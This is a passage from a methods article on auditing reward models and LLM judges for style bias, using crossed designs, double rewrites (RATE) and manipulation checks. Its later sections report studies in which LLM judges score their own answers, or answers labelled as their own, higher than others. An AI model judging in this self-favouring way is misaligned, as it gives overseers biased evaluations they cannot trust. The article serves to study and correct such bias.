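
The three accuracies also don't show the kind of interaction that Weon and Kang measured in the code audit, where correctness counted for less when both programs had comments. The equivalent in RM-Bench would be a lower accuracy when both responses have Markdown than when both are concise. Normal accuracy averages those comparisons, which lie on the diagonal of the table. An auditor who wants to know whether rich formatting makes errors harder for the model to detect needs the nine separate results.

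*Rubrics on Trial* (2026), which tests judges that write their own scoring criteria, uses only the top row, where the correct response stays concise and the style of the incorrect one varies. Accuracy generally fell as the incorrect response became longer or more formatted, most sharply in chat and safety. But this row alone doesn't show how much the correct response would have gained from the same styling.

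### RM-Bench scores in 2025 and 2026

The best models now do well even on the hard comparisons. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes reward models trained on 26 million selected comparisons. The strongest, an experimental version also trained on comparisons with corrected labels, reached 93.5% on the hard group. LLM judges can come close to this overall. *Skill-RM* (2026), a method that gives a judge structured evaluation instructions, scored 91.5% with a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model but only 84.2% with a larger one.

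Reward models trained on smaller public datasets still have the old pattern. Miao, Liang and Du (2026), in *AdaJudge*, trained several on about 40,500 comparisons, and Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, trained one on roughly 75,000. The models in both papers had hard accuracies below 50%. Wang and colleagues then reweighted the training comparisons to reduce the preference for style and retrained the model.

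| Reward model | Source | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Liu and colleagues | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | *Skywork-Reward-V2* | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 | 92.8 |
| The same, experimental version | *Skywork-Reward-V2* | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 | 96.0 |
| AdaJudge on Qwen3-8B | Miao and colleagues | 93.5 | 76.8 | 43.0 | 71.1 |
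| Gemma 2 9B, ordinary training | Wang and colleagues | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B, reweighted training | Wang and colleagues | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 |

The last two rows have almost the same overall score, although the second model is much less sensitive to style. Its easy accuracy fell by 14.0 points and its hard accuracy rose by 14.2, so the two changes nearly cancel in the average. An overall score can also rise while the preference for style gets stronger. When Miao and colleagues applied their method to a small model, Phi-3.5-mini, the overall score rose from 58.0 to 59.8, while hard accuracy fell from 34.7 to 21.1. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, report an overall score of 75.7 for their best model and break it down by domain but not by style, so we can't tell how much response style affects it.

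The effect of the reweighting also varied by domain. In chat, the difference between easy and hard accuracy shrank from 60.6 points to almost zero, and normal accuracy barely changed. In code, the difference stayed at about 44 points. For safety prompts that should be answered, where the incorrect response is a refusal, normal accuracy dropped from 92.2% to 75.4%. Wang and colleagues point out that a full answer is usually much longer than a refusal, so training that crudely penalizes length can also penalize the correct response.

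### Why an interaction can depend on the scale

An interaction in scores can disappear when we convert the scores to probabilities, and a new one can appear. Suppose comments add exactly 1 point to any program and correctness adds exactly 2, so that there is no interaction in the scores. Each program competes with a rival that scores the same as the terse buggy one, and the Bradley–Terry rule gives the chance of winning:

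| Program | Lead over the rival | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Terse buggy | 0 | 50% |
| Commented buggy | 1 | 73% |
| Terse correct | 2 | 88% |
| Commented correct | 3 | 95% |

Comments now add 23 percentage points to the buggy program's chances and only 7 to the correct one's. The reward model has not changed. The effects differ because the correct program's chances were already near 100% and had little room to rise.

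An interaction in a measured score may not exist in the quantity the score is meant to measure. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, gives an example from memory research. People try to recall something after 5 or 20 seconds under two conditions, and the probability of a correct answer drops more between the two delays in the second condition. This doesn't establish that people forget faster in that condition, because the probability is only an indirect measure of how much information they have kept. Loftus drew four possible curves relating the probability to the amount of information kept. The interaction also exists in the amount of information under two of the curves, but it disappears under the third and reverses under the fourth.

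The RM-Bench scores from 2024 have the same ambiguity. For the leading model, giving the correct response the richer style raised accuracy by 14.3 points over the normal comparisons, and giving the incorrect response that style lowered it by 28.1 points. The loss is about twice the gain in percentage points, but the two are close in log-odds (1.22 and 1.01), so most of the asymmetry comes from measuring in percentages.

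Progress since then also looks different on the two scales. The difference between easy and hard accuracy fell by about 90%, from 42.4 points for the 2024 leader to 4.1 points for the best Skywork-Reward-V2 model. In log-odds, it fell by just over half, from 2.23 to 1.04. Style causes far fewer mistakes in the newer model, partly because the model is much better at recognising correct answers.

Ratings from an LLM judge can produce the same effect. If a good answer gets 9 out of 10, better formatting can add at most one point, while a poor answer has more room to gain. *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, a methods article for psychologists, lists bounded scales among the situations where an interaction can depend on the choice of scale.

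### Which interactions survive, and which scale to use

Loftus found that a crossover interaction survives any rescaling that keeps the scores in the same order. In a crossover, a factor raises the outcome at one level of the other factor and lowers it at another. For example, comments raised the smaller OpenAssistant model's scores and lowered the larger one's, and no such rescaling could make those two effects equal.

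In the code audit, comments raised the average score of both correct and buggy programs, so the interaction of −0.071 is not a crossover. Stretching the upper part of the scale would remove the interaction. *Buy three but get only two* (2014) shows that the smallest of the three effects in a two-by-two design is always ambiguous in this way, and the interaction is the smallest effect here.

This is a less serious problem for reward models than for memory research. Loftus's warning applies when nobody knows the exact curve relating the measurement to the quantity of interest. An auditor can read a reward model's score directly, and the Bradley–Terry rule converts score differences into probabilities. For an LLM judge that returns only verdicts, the rule is an assumption that may fit badly.

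The right scale therefore depends on how people use the preference model. Reinforcement learning uses the scores themselves, so points are the natural unit for studying what it encourages. In the code audit, fixing a bug raised the score by 0.158 points in terse code but only 0.087 in commented code, so a language model that had learned to comment everything would gain less from also writing correct code. Best-of-n selection uses only the order of the scores, so the useful measure is how often the worse response scores higher. For a published win rate, percentage points show how many verdicts an attribute changes.

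Log-odds are better than percentage points for comparing how strongly a judge responds to an attribute in easy and difficult cases, because differences in percentage points shrink near 0% and 100%. A logistic regression tests for interactions in log-odds, but readers of a win-rate table may look for them in percentage points. If auditors publish the result for every cell, readers can check for interactions on both scales.

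## Changing one attribute of a text without changing others

For a crossed design to work, the texts in its cells must differ only in the intended factors. Weon and Kang used code, so they could run each program to confirm that comments had not changed its results. Prose has no equivalent test, and a language model told to change one attribute of an answer often changes several.

Reber and colleagues asked GPT-4o to switch the sentiment of chatbot responses and change nothing else. In one response, the chatbot apologised for not understanding and asked what the user meant by "task rabbit". The positive version began with "Certainly!" and explained what Task Rabbit is. ArmoRM, a public reward model, gave the original 0.077 and the rewrite 0.108, but the rewrite had also answered the question. Another response listed what a degree in criminal justice can do for a student. The negative version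 changed the facts as well as the tone by listing what the degree can't do, and the score fell from 0.107 to 0.039.

Developers who train reward models on rewritten answers have the same problem. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, call perfect counterfactual texts intractable and use approximate ones from a language model instead. They point out that other attributes can change along with the target attribute, as when a clearer answer is also longer.

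### When one attribute implies others

Editing a single phrase can change what a reader believes about other attributes. *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* (Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey, 2018) discusses this problem in surveys that describe a hypothetical country as a democracy to some respondents and as a non-democracy to others, then ask whether they would support attacking it. Real democracies are more often rich and European, so respondents may be reacting to the wealth or location they have inferred.

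Two versions of a text are information equivalent if they leave the reader with the same beliefs about everything except the attribute of interest. If $Z$ is the version and $B_i$ stands for respondent $i$'s beliefs about the background, the condition is

$$B_i(Z = 1) = B_i(Z = 0) \quad \text{for every respondent } i$$

Random assignment does not guarantee this, because respondents make the inference after reading the text. When the condition fails, the measured effect may not resemble the effect of the attribute itself. Dafoe and colleagues found signs that researchers were aware of the problem in only 14% of the scenario-based survey experiments they reviewed.

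In a test of the condition, 3,080 Americans read about a country close to building a nuclear bomb. They then answered placebo questions, which should get the same answers in both groups. These asked about ten characteristics of the country ten years earlier, such as its region, religion and wealth. In the basic version of the survey, the two groups' answers differed on all ten, each time in the predicted direction.

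Telling respondents that the situation was general and not about a specific country had little effect. Stating the country's alliances, trade and military strength reduced the differences on those topics and closely related ones, but not on region, religion or wealth. The most effective remedy gave the form of government an accidental cause. In that version, a gunman shot the president of a fragile democracy, and the president either survived and democracy continued, or died and the army took over. Because luck decided the outcome, respondents could infer little from it about the country's background.

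A preference model may also respond to attributes that a text only implies. If formal answers in the training data were usually more accurate, a formal tone can raise the score because the model treats it as a sign of accuracy. An auditor predicting how much a chatbot's score will rise if it writes formally needs the whole effect, including anything that formality implies, but an auditor testing whether a judge rewards formality itself has to hold the implied accuracy constant.

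An auditor can use the survey methods with an LLM judge. The instructions could state that both answers are correct, or that a program chose the tone at random. The auditor can then ask the judge to rate the accuracy of both versions as a placebo question. Reward models return only a score, so the auditor can't question them this way.

### Rewriting a response twice

Reber and colleagues' method, RATE, deals with unwanted changes in the text itself. They compare three estimators of an attribute's effect. Let $R(y)$ be the score of response $y$, and let $w_i$ be 1 if response $i$ has the attribute and 0 otherwise. Let $\mathrm{Re}(y, 1)$ be a rewrite of $y$ with the attribute, and $\mathrm{Re}(y, 0)$ a rewrite without it.

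The naive estimator, described earlier, is the mean score of responses with the attribute minus the mean score of responses without it.

The single-rewrite estimator compares each original with its own rewrite and averages the differences:

$$
\tilde\delta_i =
\begin{cases}
R(y_i) - R(\mathrm{Re}(y_i, 0)) & \text{if } w_i = 1 \\
R(\mathrm{Re}(y_i, 1)) - R(y_i) & \text{if } w_i = 0
\end{cases}
$$

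The double-rewrite estimator, which is RATE, has the language model rewrite the rewrite to restore the original level of the attribute. The original text then drops out of the comparison:

$$
\delta_i =
\begin{cases}
R(\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y_i, 0), 1)) - R(\mathrm{Re}(y_i, 0)) & \text{if } w_i = 1 \\
R(\mathrm{Re}(y_i, 1)) - R(\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y_i, 1), 0)) & \text{if } w_i = 0
\end{cases}
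$$

One of the film reviews with planted typos shows the difference. The attribute is whether the review starts with a vowel, which should not affect the score. GPT-4o corrected the typos on the first pass, although nobody had asked it to:

| Version | Opening words | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | "It wsa great to see smoe" | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | "Great to see some" | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | "It was great to see some" | −5.6 |

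The single-rewrite estimate for this review is −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, which would mean that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points. The double-rewrite estimate is −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0.

To see why this works in general, split the score into two parts that add up. Let $A(w)$ be the part that depends on the attribute and on everything the rewriter leaves alone, and let $E$ be the part that depends on things the rewriter may change, such as typos. For a response that has the attribute,

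$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{single rewrite:} \quad & A(1) - A(0) + \big[E_{\text{original}} - E_{\text{first rewrite}}\big] \\
\text{double rewrite:} \quad & A(1) - A(0) + \big[E_{\text{second rewrite}} - E_{\text{first rewrite}}\big]
\end{aligned}
$$

The bracket in the upper line compares a person's writing with GPT-4o's, while the bracket in the lower line compares two texts that GPT-4o has rewritten. If GPT-4o always corrects typos, the lower bracket is exactly zero. If its side effects vary at random, the lower bracket averages to zero over many responses, although the side effects may still differ within any one pair.

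Reber and colleagues also publish eight randomly chosen examples from their length experiment, with scores from ArmoRM. One is an informal explanation of the controls in shooting games, with sentences that begin in lower case. GPT-4o's longer version is also more polished, and the score rises from 0.117 to 0.155. When GPT-4o shortens that version, the text stays polished and scores 0.147. The single-rewrite estimate of the effect of length is 0.038, and the double-rewrite estimate is 0.007. Over all eight examples, the two estimates average 0.019 and 0.002. Eight texts are too few to estimate the effect of length, but they show how much of a single-rewrite estimate can come from changes other than length.

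### Tests on attributes that should have no effect

Reber and colleagues used the film reviews to test all three estimators against a nearly certain answer. As the share of misspelt words grew, the naive and single-rewrite estimates both became more negative, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

Reber and colleagues also ran a test with a sentiment classifier instead of a reward model. The classifier scores how positive a text is, and length should hardly affect that score. They built eleven datasets of about 9,000 film reviews each. In the first, half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones were long. In the last, all the positive reviews were long and all the negative ones were short. The naive estimate of the effect of length was highly sensitive to this change. The estimates from both rewriting methods stayed near zero, although the single-rewrite estimate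 drifted downwards.

The single rewrite can do well in such a test because its errors have opposite signs in the two groups. Suppose the attribute adds 0.2 points and GPT-4o's polishing adds 0.3. When a response lacks the attribute, rewriting adds both, so the estimated effect is 0.5. When a response has the attribute, rewriting removes 0.2 and adds 0.3. The original then scores 0.1 lower than the rewrite, so the estimate is −0.1. If the groups are the same size and need the same amount of polishing, the average is the correct 0.2. In the typo experiment, the errors did not cancel because only one group had planted typos.

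On real reward models, the naive estimator gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. These differences affect how we judge attempts to fix a model. The company NCSOFT built a reward model to reduce several supposed biases of FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, including a preference for length. By RATE's estimate, the improvement on length was smaller than it first appeared, and the new model may have started to penalise complexity.

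### Responses that have the attribute and responses that lack it

Adding an attribute to responses that lack it can change the reward by a different amount than removing it from responses that have it. Suppose the short answers in a dataset leave out useful steps, and lengthening them raises the reward by 0.6 points. The long answers are repetitive, and shortening them lowers it by only 0.1. The average effect of length is then 0.35 if half of the answers are long and 0.15 if 90% are, even with the same reward model.

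The average treatment effect on the treated is the effect among responses that already have the attribute, and the average treatment effect on the untreated is the effect among those that don't. RATE estimates the two separately, then weights each by its group's share of the dataset. Reber and colleagues found that the two effects can differ substantially on real reward models, with helpfulness as one example. The effects differ because the attribute interacts with the rest of the text, which is not the same in the two groups.

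An auditor should report the effect that matches the intended use. A developer who wants a chatbot to give fuller answers needs the effect on responses that are now short, while one considering a word limit needs the effect on responses that are now long. A single-rewrite estimate is particularly unreliable for these separate effects. In the polishing example, it would give 0.5 for one group and −0.1 for the other when the true effect was 0.2 in both.

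### When the errors do not cancel

The proof that RATE gives the right answer on average assumes that the rewriter's side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. GPT-4o's typo corrections fit this assumption if they are equally common in rewrites that make a text more positive and in rewrites that make it more negative.

Rewriting a text twice often does not cancel the effect of a change in meaning. One response in the sentiment data said that potatoes, tomatoes and other vegetables were popular choices. The negative version called them unpopular, and the second rewrite, which was positive again, called them unique and exciting. The three versions scored 0.109, 0.090 and 0.107, respectively. Only the negative version contains a false statement, so the estimated effect of sentiment for this response, 0.018, may be partly an effect of accuracy. Length has a similar problem, because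 a rewriter told to lengthen an answer may add information and one told to shorten it may remove some.

The proof also assumes that side effects don't interact with the target attribute, so that they add the same amount to the score at every level of it. Suppose length adds 0.6 points to clean text but only 0.2 to text full of typos, and the original responses are full of typos. GPT-4o corrects the typos on the first pass, so RATE compares two clean texts and returns 0.6. That is correct for clean text but three times the effect in the original responses. The code audit found a real interaction of this kind, in which correctness raised scores less in commented code. If a rewriter added comments on every pass, RATE would understate the value of correctness in uncommented code.

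RATE measures the effect of an attribute in text that has been through the rewriter. This matters little if the reward model will score polished chatbot responses, but could matter a great deal for student essays or forum posts. RATE alone can't show whether the effect differs in the original text, because the rewriter removes typos before the comparison. To test for this, the auditor could use a script to put the same typos back into both rewrites and score them again. If the effect of the attribute changes, the additivity assumption is wrong.

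Reber and colleagues present their assumptions as sufficient conditions, so RATE may still work when those assumptions don't hold exactly. However, no statistical correction can help when the attribute doesn't apply to the text. For example, two sentiment rewrites turned a neutral question about folding clothes into one about whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size". Reber and colleagues looked for such cases by reading the rewrites, and used only datasets in which the attribute was consistently well defined.

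### Length is not one attribute

The effect of lengthening a text on its score depends on what is added. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini always chose an elaborated answer over a terse one with the same content, but penalised obvious filler. Word count would not distinguish the two, so they recorded whether an answer was elaborated instead. The preference for elaboration also varies by judge. In their main benchmark, the fitted coefficient for elaboration was +1.78 for Llama-3.1-8B and −0.50 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

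Weon and Kang found the same kind of reversal in code. The commented versions in their main experiment had a docstring, a description placed at the start of a function. Besides that style and the single comment line, they tried three others on the same correct programs:

| Addition to a correct program | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Docstring, comments between lines, closing comment (main experiment) | +0.083 |
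| Comment above the function, docstring listing inputs and outputs, comment before the return line | −0.159 |
| One comment line | −0.227 |
| Docstring at the top of the file and blank lines | −0.340 |
| Comment at the end of every statement | −1.150 |

The programs in the first two rows had almost the same average length (474 and 466 characters) and the same average number of lines. Programs in both rows had a docstring and two comments. The reward model still raised the score for one style and lowered it for the other. Two auditors who had each tried only one style might therefore have reached opposite conclusions about comments.

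This also explains why correcting for length can increase the apparent effect of a style. When Weon and Kang fitted a straight line predicting the score from the number of characters and subtracted the prediction, the apparent effect of the docstring style on correct code grew from 0.083 to 0.620. More flexible curves gave 0.477 and 0.334, and a curve that could only rise with length left the effect almost unchanged. None of these corrections eliminated the effect, because a formula that uses only length must treat all additions of the same size alike.

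The padded and truncated pairs in *Judging the Judges* separate length from completeness. The 50 padded responses were about 2.8 times as long as the originals, with no new facts, and the 25 truncated ones stopped after about 40% of the text. A judge's results on the two sets together suggest what it responds to:

| What the judge responds to | Padded against original | Complete against truncated |
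|---|---|---|
| Length only | Prefers the padded one | Prefers the complete one |
| Quality only | No preference, or prefers the original | Prefers the complete one |
| Neither | No preference | Chooses at random |

Only the padded pairs can separate a preference for length from a preference for quality, because in the truncated pairs the longer response is also better. Gemini Flash wrote the padding, so the two Gemini judges that favoured it may have been responding partly to their own family's style. That can't explain Llama's preference for padding, which was the strongest.

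An audit report should therefore describe what the experimenter added, such as authoritative-sounding clauses, repetition or a worked example. Likewise, the length effect that RATE estimates is the effect of whatever GPT-4o adds and removes when prompted to make an answer longer or shorter.

### Checking the manipulation

In psychology, a manipulation check tests whether an experiment changed what it was supposed to change. In an audit of texts, it should also test for changes in attributes that were supposed to stay the same.

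The simplest check is to measure the target attribute in every version. An early analysis in *Judging the Judges* assumed that the first response was the longer one, which was true of only 34 of the 50 padded pairs. The corrected analysis looked up which response was longer. With RATE, the auditor should compare the lengths of the original and the second rewrite. If GPT-4o lengthens a short answer and then cuts only part of the addition, the two rewrites differ less in length than the auditor intended, and the estimated effect may be too small.

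Reading a sample of rewrites catches errors that counts would miss. Reber and colleagues noticed that when an original response was phrased as a question, GPT-4o often answered it instead of rewriting it, so they added an instruction to rewrite the question without answering it.

The auditor should also have someone rate the attributes meant to stay constant, without knowing which version is which. In a separate experiment, Weon and Kang tested a model that scores how relevant a sentence is to a question. When they substituted synonyms for words that a sentence shared with the question, leaving the answer untouched, the average score fell by 5.02 points. They also appended words from the question to sentences that did not contain the answer, and the average score rose by 8.57 points.

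An LLM judge then rated 120 edited sentences and their originals in random order. It gave the same verdict before and after the edit on whether the sentence contained the answer for 93% of the synonym edits and 98% of the edits that appended words. Its fluency ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, fell from 4.8 to 2.7 with the synonym edits and from 4.1 to 1.4 with the appended words. Lost fluency could therefore explain part of the drop in relevance scores after the synonym edits. It probably doesn't explain why relevance scores rose after words were appended, since those sentences also became less fluent.

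A classifier can look for differences that human readers miss. In the code audit, Weon and Kang tried to predict whether a program was correct from nine formatting measurements, which should not have been possible. Given one correct and one buggy program, the classifier scored the correct one higher 63.8% of the time because their layouts differed. After Weon and Kang removed this difference, the figure was exactly 50%. To get a meaningful figure, they had to keep all versions of a problem together in either the training data or the test data. When they split the versions up, the figure fell to 39.8%, because the classifier learned the label of one program and applied it to a near-identical version with the opposite label.

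The change must also be in the part of the text that the model processes. Many models cut off long inputs, which could make two versions identical if they differ only near the end. Weon and Kang confirmed that their longest input had 328 tokens, well below the limit of 512.

Some checks use the preference model's own scores. If a rewrite changes only the target attribute, reversing it should restore the original distribution of scores. Reber and colleagues found that it did not for sentiment rewrites scored by ArmoRM, which shows that GPT-4o had also changed other things. They suggest repeating the RATE estimate on datasets that differ in how strongly the target correlates with another attribute. If the estimate changes with the correlation, the side effects are not cancelling. A stable estimate is some evidence that they are, but it doesn't rule out the interaction with typos described above,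 because the rewriter removes the typos from every dataset.

An auditor could also adapt a technique that Srivastava and colleagues use in training. They attach a pair of answers to an unrelated question and train the reward model to score them equally, since neither answer is relevant to it. In an audit, if a score gap persists under an unrelated question, it can't be due to how well the answers address the original question, and may instead come from length, tone or polish.

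When a version fails a check, the auditor should repair it or drop every version of that base item. Dropping only the failed version leaves different questions in different cells, so question difficulty could again affect the comparison. The auditor should also report how many items were dropped, because the attribute may have an unusual effect on texts that are hard to rewrite without changing other attributes.

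## Separating who wrote an answer from who the judge is told wrote it

LLM judges often score their own answers higher than other models' answers, a pattern known as self-preference. A judge's own answer differs from another model's in several ways at once: it may be better, its style is familiar to the judge, and in some systems a label identifies the judge as its author. An auditor can change the judge, the label or the style while keeping the rest fixed, but can't assign authorship the way Weon and Kang added comments to code, because editing a text doesn't change who wrote it.

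### Keeping the answer and changing the judge

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight language models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. The same models then ranked all the answers to each question without seeing which model had written them. Claude Opus 5 placed its own answer above a competitor's in 99.4% of comparisons. The other judges also ranked Opus first overall, so the high rate may not reflect self-preference.

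To control for quality, Ansari and colleagues compared the rank each answer got from the model that wrote it with the average rank it got from the other seven judges. All eight judges ranked the same text, so any quality they agreed on cancels out. On average, judges ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. The gap was 0.97 places for Opus and 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Even Qwen 3.8 27B, which ranked its own answer above only 18.8% of competitors, ranked it 0.32 places higher than the other judges did.

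This comparison can't separate a judge's preference for its own style from standards it applies both when writing and judging. A judge could also be right about its own answer when the other judges are wrong, and Ansari and colleagues had not yet compared the rankings with doctors' judgements.

### Matching answers on quality

Another approach is to compare the judge's own answer with an equally good answer from another model. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, looked at cases where the judge's own answer was worse than a rival's. A judge that votes for its own answer here may favour itself, or it may be guessing because the question is too hard for it. They therefore replaced the judge's answer with another model's answer that had also lost to the rival, and repeated the comparison:

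$$\text{excess} = P(\text{vote for own worse answer}) - P(\text{vote for another model's worse answer})$$

On a reading-comprehension test, Llama 4 Scout voted for its own worse answers with an average probability of 35.3%, but the excess was only 6.5 percentage points. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probability was 33.5% and the excess was −7.6 points. Across reproductions of four earlier studies, this correction removed an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, though Gemma 2 9B still had an excess of 22.9 points on a set of open-ended instructions.

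Two wrong answers can still differ in how obvious the mistake is. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked judges whether programs had passed particular tests, which can be checked by running the code. When a program had failed a test, GPT-5 wrongly said it had passed 38.0% of the time for its own code and 1.9% of the time for code from other model families, a ratio of 20. But a strong model's bugs tend to be harder to spot. When Pombal and colleagues compared GPT-5's code only with Claude 4.5 Sonnet's, on tests that both had failed, the ratio was about 5.5.

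If there is no correct answer, human scores can stand in for quality. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, fitted a regression that, leaving out some smaller terms, has the form

$$\text{judge's score} = \delta_j + \beta_j \times \text{human score} + \gamma_j \times \text{own} + \lambda \times \text{same family}$$

Here $\delta_j$ is the leniency of judge $j$, $\beta_j$ is how closely its scores follow human scores, and $\gamma_j$ is the bonus it gives its own answers. The bonus was positive for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and negative for Llama 3 8B. This method assumes that judges and people otherwise share the same preferences. If a judge favors long answers more than people do and also writes long answers, the regression will count part of its preference for length as self-preference.

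### Judging story plans that contain no generated prose

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed writing style from the experiment by having models judge choices instead of prose. The experiment started with 200 ready-made constraints, each a sentence describing an event, character, setting or style for a story. Ten models each chose 20 constraints for a single story and repeated the task 30 times, which gave 300 selections but no written stories.

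Each of the ten models then judged all 300 selections three times without labels, for a total of 9,000 runs. They scored each selection from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence, dimensionality (how much the constraints depend on one another) and tellability (whether the story is worth telling). A simple classifier could still identify which model had made an unlabeled selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing.

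Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections a higher average score. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated its selections highly. To adjust for this, Chae and colleagues fitted

$$\text{score} = \beta_0 + \beta_S \times \text{self} + u_{\text{judge}} + v_{\text{selector}} + w_{\text{selection}}$$

The last three terms are random effects, which adjust for how severe each judge is, how good each model's selections are and how good each individual selection is. The coefficient $\beta_S$ is the self-preference that remains. With all ten judges, it was 0.181 points (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.23).

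Two of the judges, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, barely distinguished between selections, with at least 81% of their ratings on every dimension falling on two adjacent scores. Such a judge can look biased in this regression. Suppose it gives everything 5.5, while the other judges rate its selections a point below average. The regression then predicts that it will also rate its own selections a point lower, and the gap between that prediction and 5.5 is treated as self-preference. Without these two judges, $\beta_S$ fell to 0.003, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.06.

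Chae and colleagues also kept all ten judges and let self-preference vary between them. The average was again 0.181, but the interval widened to between −0.08 and 0.44, so the data are compatible with an average self-preference of zero or quite a large one. The estimated effect had a standard deviation of 0.41 points across judges, so some judges may favour their own selections while others mark them down.

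### Crossing the true source with the label

The second experiment varied the label and the true source independently. For each judge, Chae and colleagues found 40 pairs of selections, one made by the judge and one by another model, that the judge had scored within 0.25 points of each other overall and within 1 point on each dimension in the blind experiment. The judge then scored each selection separately, three times labeled as "your own selection" and three times as the selection of "another language model". This gave 4,800 runs.

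Neither label named a model, because names carry reputations. Chae and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which the name Claude raised scores and the name Gemini lowered them. The average scores with the anonymous labels were:

| True source | Labelled as the judge's own | Labelled as another model's | Effect of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 | +0.42 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 | +0.43 |
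| Effect of the source | +0.01 | +0.02 | |

The regression was

$$\text{score} = \beta_0 + \beta_L \times \text{label} + \beta_A \times \text{source} + \beta_{LA} \times \text{label} \times \text{source} + u_{\text{judge}} + w_{\text{selection}}$$

where label and source are each 1 for the judge itself and 0 for another model. The estimates match the table. $\beta_L$ was 0.43, the effect of the label on other models' selections. $\beta_A$ was 0.02 (p = 0.69), the effect of the source when the label named another model. The interaction $\beta_{LA}$ was −0.01 (p = 0.82). Only the label had a detectable effect, and it raised the score on all four dimensions, by between 0.29 and 0.57 points.

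Chae and colleagues matched the pairs on the judge's own blind scores, so the missing effect of source is not further evidence against self-preference. If a judge added half a point to its own selections, the matching would pair them with selections from other models that were really half a point better, and the scores would still be about equal. Chae and colleagues therefore treat this result as a check that the matching worked. The interaction between source and label is more informative, because the matching did not force it to be zero. The label had about the same effect whether it was true or false.

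All ten judges scored selections higher when they were labelled as the judge's own. Six judges raised their scores above the blind scores for selections labelled as their own and lowered them below the blind scores for selections labelled as another model's. Only the increase was reliable for Claude Opus 4.7 (0.28 points), and only the decrease was reliable for GPT-5.5 (0.34 points).

Chae and colleagues repeated the labelled experiment with 90 research proposals that another model had rewritten in a uniform style. Labelling a proposal as the judge's own raised its overall score by about 0.20 points on a ten-point scale and its novelty score by 0.24, but lowered its feasibility score by 0.12. A general bonus for work labelled as the judge's own would not lower one of the scores, so the judge may be inferring something about the content from the label, as respondents to Dafoe and colleagues'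 survey did when they read that a country was a democracy.

Telling a model which model it is can also create a preference. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, asked GPT-4o to match positive and negative words with the names GPT and Claude. When GPT-4o was queried through the API and not told its identity, its answers favoured GPT on 51.3% of the words. This rose to 91.2% when its instructions identified it as ChatGPT, and fell to 0.4% when they identified it as Claude. Matching words with names is very different from judging answers, but the experiment changed only what the model was told about itself.

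Real model names had a different effect in the medical study. When Ansari and colleagues told the judges which model had written each answer, self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. A name can work as a self-label only if the judge identifies itself by that name, and some models don't. Lehr and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, asked which version of Claude they were, both answered Claude 2.0. The names in the medical study were also always correct, so the study didn't test how a judge treats a rival's answer labeled with the judge's own name.

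### A same-family preference in ordinary answers

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, found a preference for text from the judge's own model family in blind judging of ordinary prose. They used four families of open-weight models, Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5, as both candidates and judges. The four judges each compared all six pairs of families on 194 prompts in both orders, making 9,312 judgements. No judge scored text it had written itself.

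Let $P(j,c)$ be the average support that judge $j$ gives candidate family $c$, where a win counts as 1, a loss as 0 and a tie as 0.5. If the two orders produce different winners, each candidate gets 0.5. Each judge's average support over the four candidates must be 0.5, so we can write

$$P(j,c) = 0.5 + b_c + \gamma_{jc}$$

where $b_c$ is the candidate's general strength and $\gamma_{jc}$ is the extra support from this particular judge. The $b$ terms sum to zero, as do the $\gamma$ terms for each judge and for each candidate.

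The usual statistic compares a judge's support for its own family $f$ with its average support for the other three. Their average strength is $-b_f/3$ and their average extra support is $-\gamma_{ff}/3$, so

$$\text{usual statistic} = \tfrac{4}{3}(b_f + \gamma_{ff})$$

The $b_f$ term makes the judge from a strong family look biased even when it is fair. Awuni and colleagues instead kept the candidate family fixed and compared its own judge with the other three judges. The candidate's strength then cancels:

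$$\text{corrected statistic} = \tfrac{4}{3}\gamma_{ff}$$

| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from other judges | Usual statistic | Corrected statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.160 | 0.076 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.056 | 0.034 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.057 | 0.084 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | −0.004 | 0.076 |

The usual statistic had a correlation of 0.95 with the families' Bradley–Terry ability. It made Qwen look very biased and Yi impartial, although each judge gave its own family the same lift of 7.6 percentage points. The four corrected lifts ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points, and all were statistically significant.

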